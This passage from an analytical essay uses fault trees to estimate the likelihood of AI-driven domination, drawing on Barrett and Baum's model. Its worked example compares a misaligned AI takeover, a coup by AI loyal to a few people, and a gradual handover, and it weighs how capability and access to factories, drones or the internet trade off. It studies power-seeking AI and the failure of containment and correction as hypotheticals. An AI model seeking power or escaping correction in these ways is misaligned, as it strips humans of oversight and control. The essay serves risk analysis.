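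The list would be even shorter if the outcome were domination rather than catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of the model, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. But even a superintelligence with safe goals would dominate humanity if it ruled and nobody could remove it. One condition, that the AI uses its advantage to rule, would therefore replace conditions 4, 5 and 6.

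Barrett and Baum's treatment of safe goals shows how much can depend on a single gate. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI: goals that will be safe once it is superintelligent, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to further training, and any other measure. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether one of these would be enough or all four were needed. If each measure has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is about 6 per cent when any one measure is enough, since all four would have to fail, and about 94 per cent when all four are needed.

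An analyst can also easily choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but their explanation requires both to fail. The explanation fits their definition better, since either safeguard would stop the AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that containment fails is 75 per cent with "or" and 25 per cent with "and".

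Each of the six conditions can also occur in several ways. The model has seven ways to build a seed AI, six kinds of self-improvement and two ways for a superintelligence to be free of containment. These make 84 combinations, before counting the ways safe goals could fail. A less detailed tree would have fewer minimal paths, although the danger would be the same. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

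### A worked example

A small tree can include a takeover by AI, a seizure of power by a few people and a gradual handover. The tree below and its probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | AI is capable enough to take over or run the institutions that matter | 0.6 |
| A | It has access to the computers, money and machines it would need | 0.5 |
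| N | Attempts to correct the situation fail, or nobody makes any | 0.5 |
| M | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | 0.3 |
| L | The AI is loyal to a few people who want to rule | 0.2 |
| P | Competition pushes people to hand their decisions over to AI | 0.3 |

Domination occurs if

C AND A AND N AND (M OR L OR P).

Multiplying out the brackets gives three combinations: C, A, N and M; C, A, N and L; and C, A, N and P. None contains another, so all three are minimal paths. The first is the AI takeover, and it fails if any condition is removed. Without C, the AI is too weak to succeed. Without A, it is capable but has no means to act, and without N, people stop it in time. Without M, it has no goal of taking over, so domination would require L or P instead.

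The tree has four minimal path sets. Preventing any one of C, A or N would be enough, because all three paths need each of them. Otherwise people would have to prevent all of M, L and P. Successful alignment prevents only M, so a coup or a gradual handover could still happen.

If the six conditions are independent, the chance that C, A and N all hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The chance that at least one of M, L and P holds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.608. The chance of domination is therefore 0.15 × 0.608, or 9.1 per cent.

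The three paths are not independent, because in the tree C, A and N hold for all of them or for none. The paths through M and P each have a 4.5 per cent chance, and the path through L has a 3 per cent chance. Combining these with the formula for independent events gives 1 − (0.955 × 0.97 × 0.955), or 11.5 per cent, which is too high because it treats C, A and N as if they were determined separately for each path.

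| Change | Minimal paths left | Chance of domination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9.1% |
| Halve the chance of N | 3 | 4.6% |
| Prevent M | 2 | 6.6% |
| Prevent M, but L rises to 0.4 | 2 | 8.7% |
| Prevent M and L | 1 | 4.5% |

Preventing M removes a path with a 4.5 per cent chance, but it lowers the total chance of domination by only 2.5 percentage points, because in some histories where misaligned AI would have taken over, L or P also holds and domination happens anyway. The benefit nearly disappears if AI that reliably obeys its owners makes a coup more tempting and doubles the chance of L. Halving the chance of N lowers the total more than preventing M altogether, though it might also be much harder in practice.

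### Does every path need the same three conditions?

C, A and N have great importance in the tree because they are on every path. N is on every path because domination is defined as a state that people cannot reverse. C and A are on every path partly because their definitions are flexible. They require AI to be capable "enough" and to have the access "it would need", but the capability and access needed vary greatly between paths. An AI that overthrows a government by itself may have to defeat an army. A president whose troops already obey him might need only AI that can replace unwilling officers. In a gradual handover, AI has to do people's jobs well and cheaply.

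Sienicki and Sienicki give a longer list of conditions for AI causing a catastrophe by acting on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They warn that these conditions don't guarantee a catastrophe, and that not every catastrophe requires all of them. For example, people can do severe harm with AI that has little autonomy. Autonomy would therefore be a poor choice as a condition for every path, though it matters greatly for an AI takeover.

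Failed correction may also mean something different on each path. Engineers might not notice that agents have set up a rogue deployment, soldiers might obey an unlawful order, or voters might wait too long to limit automation. A company's security team could prevent the first failure without affecting the other two.

The example can allow for this by giving each path its own independent version of A and N, with the same probabilities as before, while all three paths still share C. The chance of domination rises to 11.2 per cent, and the number of minimal path sets rises from four to 28. One of these sets is preventing C, which still blocks every path. Anyone who cannot prevent C has to prevent one other condition on each path, and with three to choose from on each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. If the conditions are really separate, "better oversight" is several projects, and success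 in one may leave the others undone.

The gradual handover may also not belong in the tree as a separate path. The critic of Kulveit and his colleagues thinks that its convincing versions involve either misaligned AI or a small group that stays in power. If so, C, A, N and P would not be enough without M or L. But adding M would make the combination contain the whole AI takeover path, and adding L would make it contain the whole coup path. Neither combination would be minimal, which would leave two minimal paths and a 6.6 per cent chance of domination. Competition would no longer have its own path, but it could still matter a great deal by making M, L or A more likely.

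### Less capability may need more access

There is no single minimum level of capability that would be enough, because the threshold depends on the defences AI faces and on what it already controls. Carlsmith notes that factories, laboratories and weapons that already run automatically would be easier for AI to control than ones that need human workers. Without such automation, an AI would have to pay, persuade or threaten people, or develop its own technology. In Karnofsky's argument, large numbers substitute for greater individual ability, so his human-level systems need enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

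Suppose human-level AI could take over only if it already ran most factories, power stations and military drones, whereas a superintelligence could do so from an ordinary internet connection. Both routes are minimal, and neither includes all the requirements of the other. Human-level AI would fail without the extra access, and an AI with only an internet connection would fail unless it were superintelligent.

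Which is more likely depends on how technology and access develop. The table leaves out the other conditions and assumes that capability and access are independent.

| | If automation spreads faster | If AI improves faster |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least human-level | 70% | 70% |
| AI runs most factories, power stations and drones | 30% | 10% |
| **Both** | **21%** | **7%** |
| AI is superintelligent | 10% | 30% |
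| It has an internet connection | 90% | 90% |
| **Both** | **9%** | **27%** |

The route that requires the least capability is more likely in one case and less likely in the other. The threshold can also change. It falls as people hand more factories and weapons over to AI, but Carlsmith expects people to have much better defences by then, some built with AI, which would raise it.

The path with the fewest conditions need not be the most likely either. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* says the classic case for AI risk assumes AI that could take over very easily. In the worked example, such an AI would need only extreme capability and M. A and N would not be separate conditions, because the AI could get whatever access it wanted and defeat any attempt to correct it. If extreme capability had a 10 per cent chance, this path would have a 3 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.3), compared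 with 4.5 per cent for the four-condition path through C, A, N and M. Keeping AI away from weapons and factories would block the longer path but not the shorter one.
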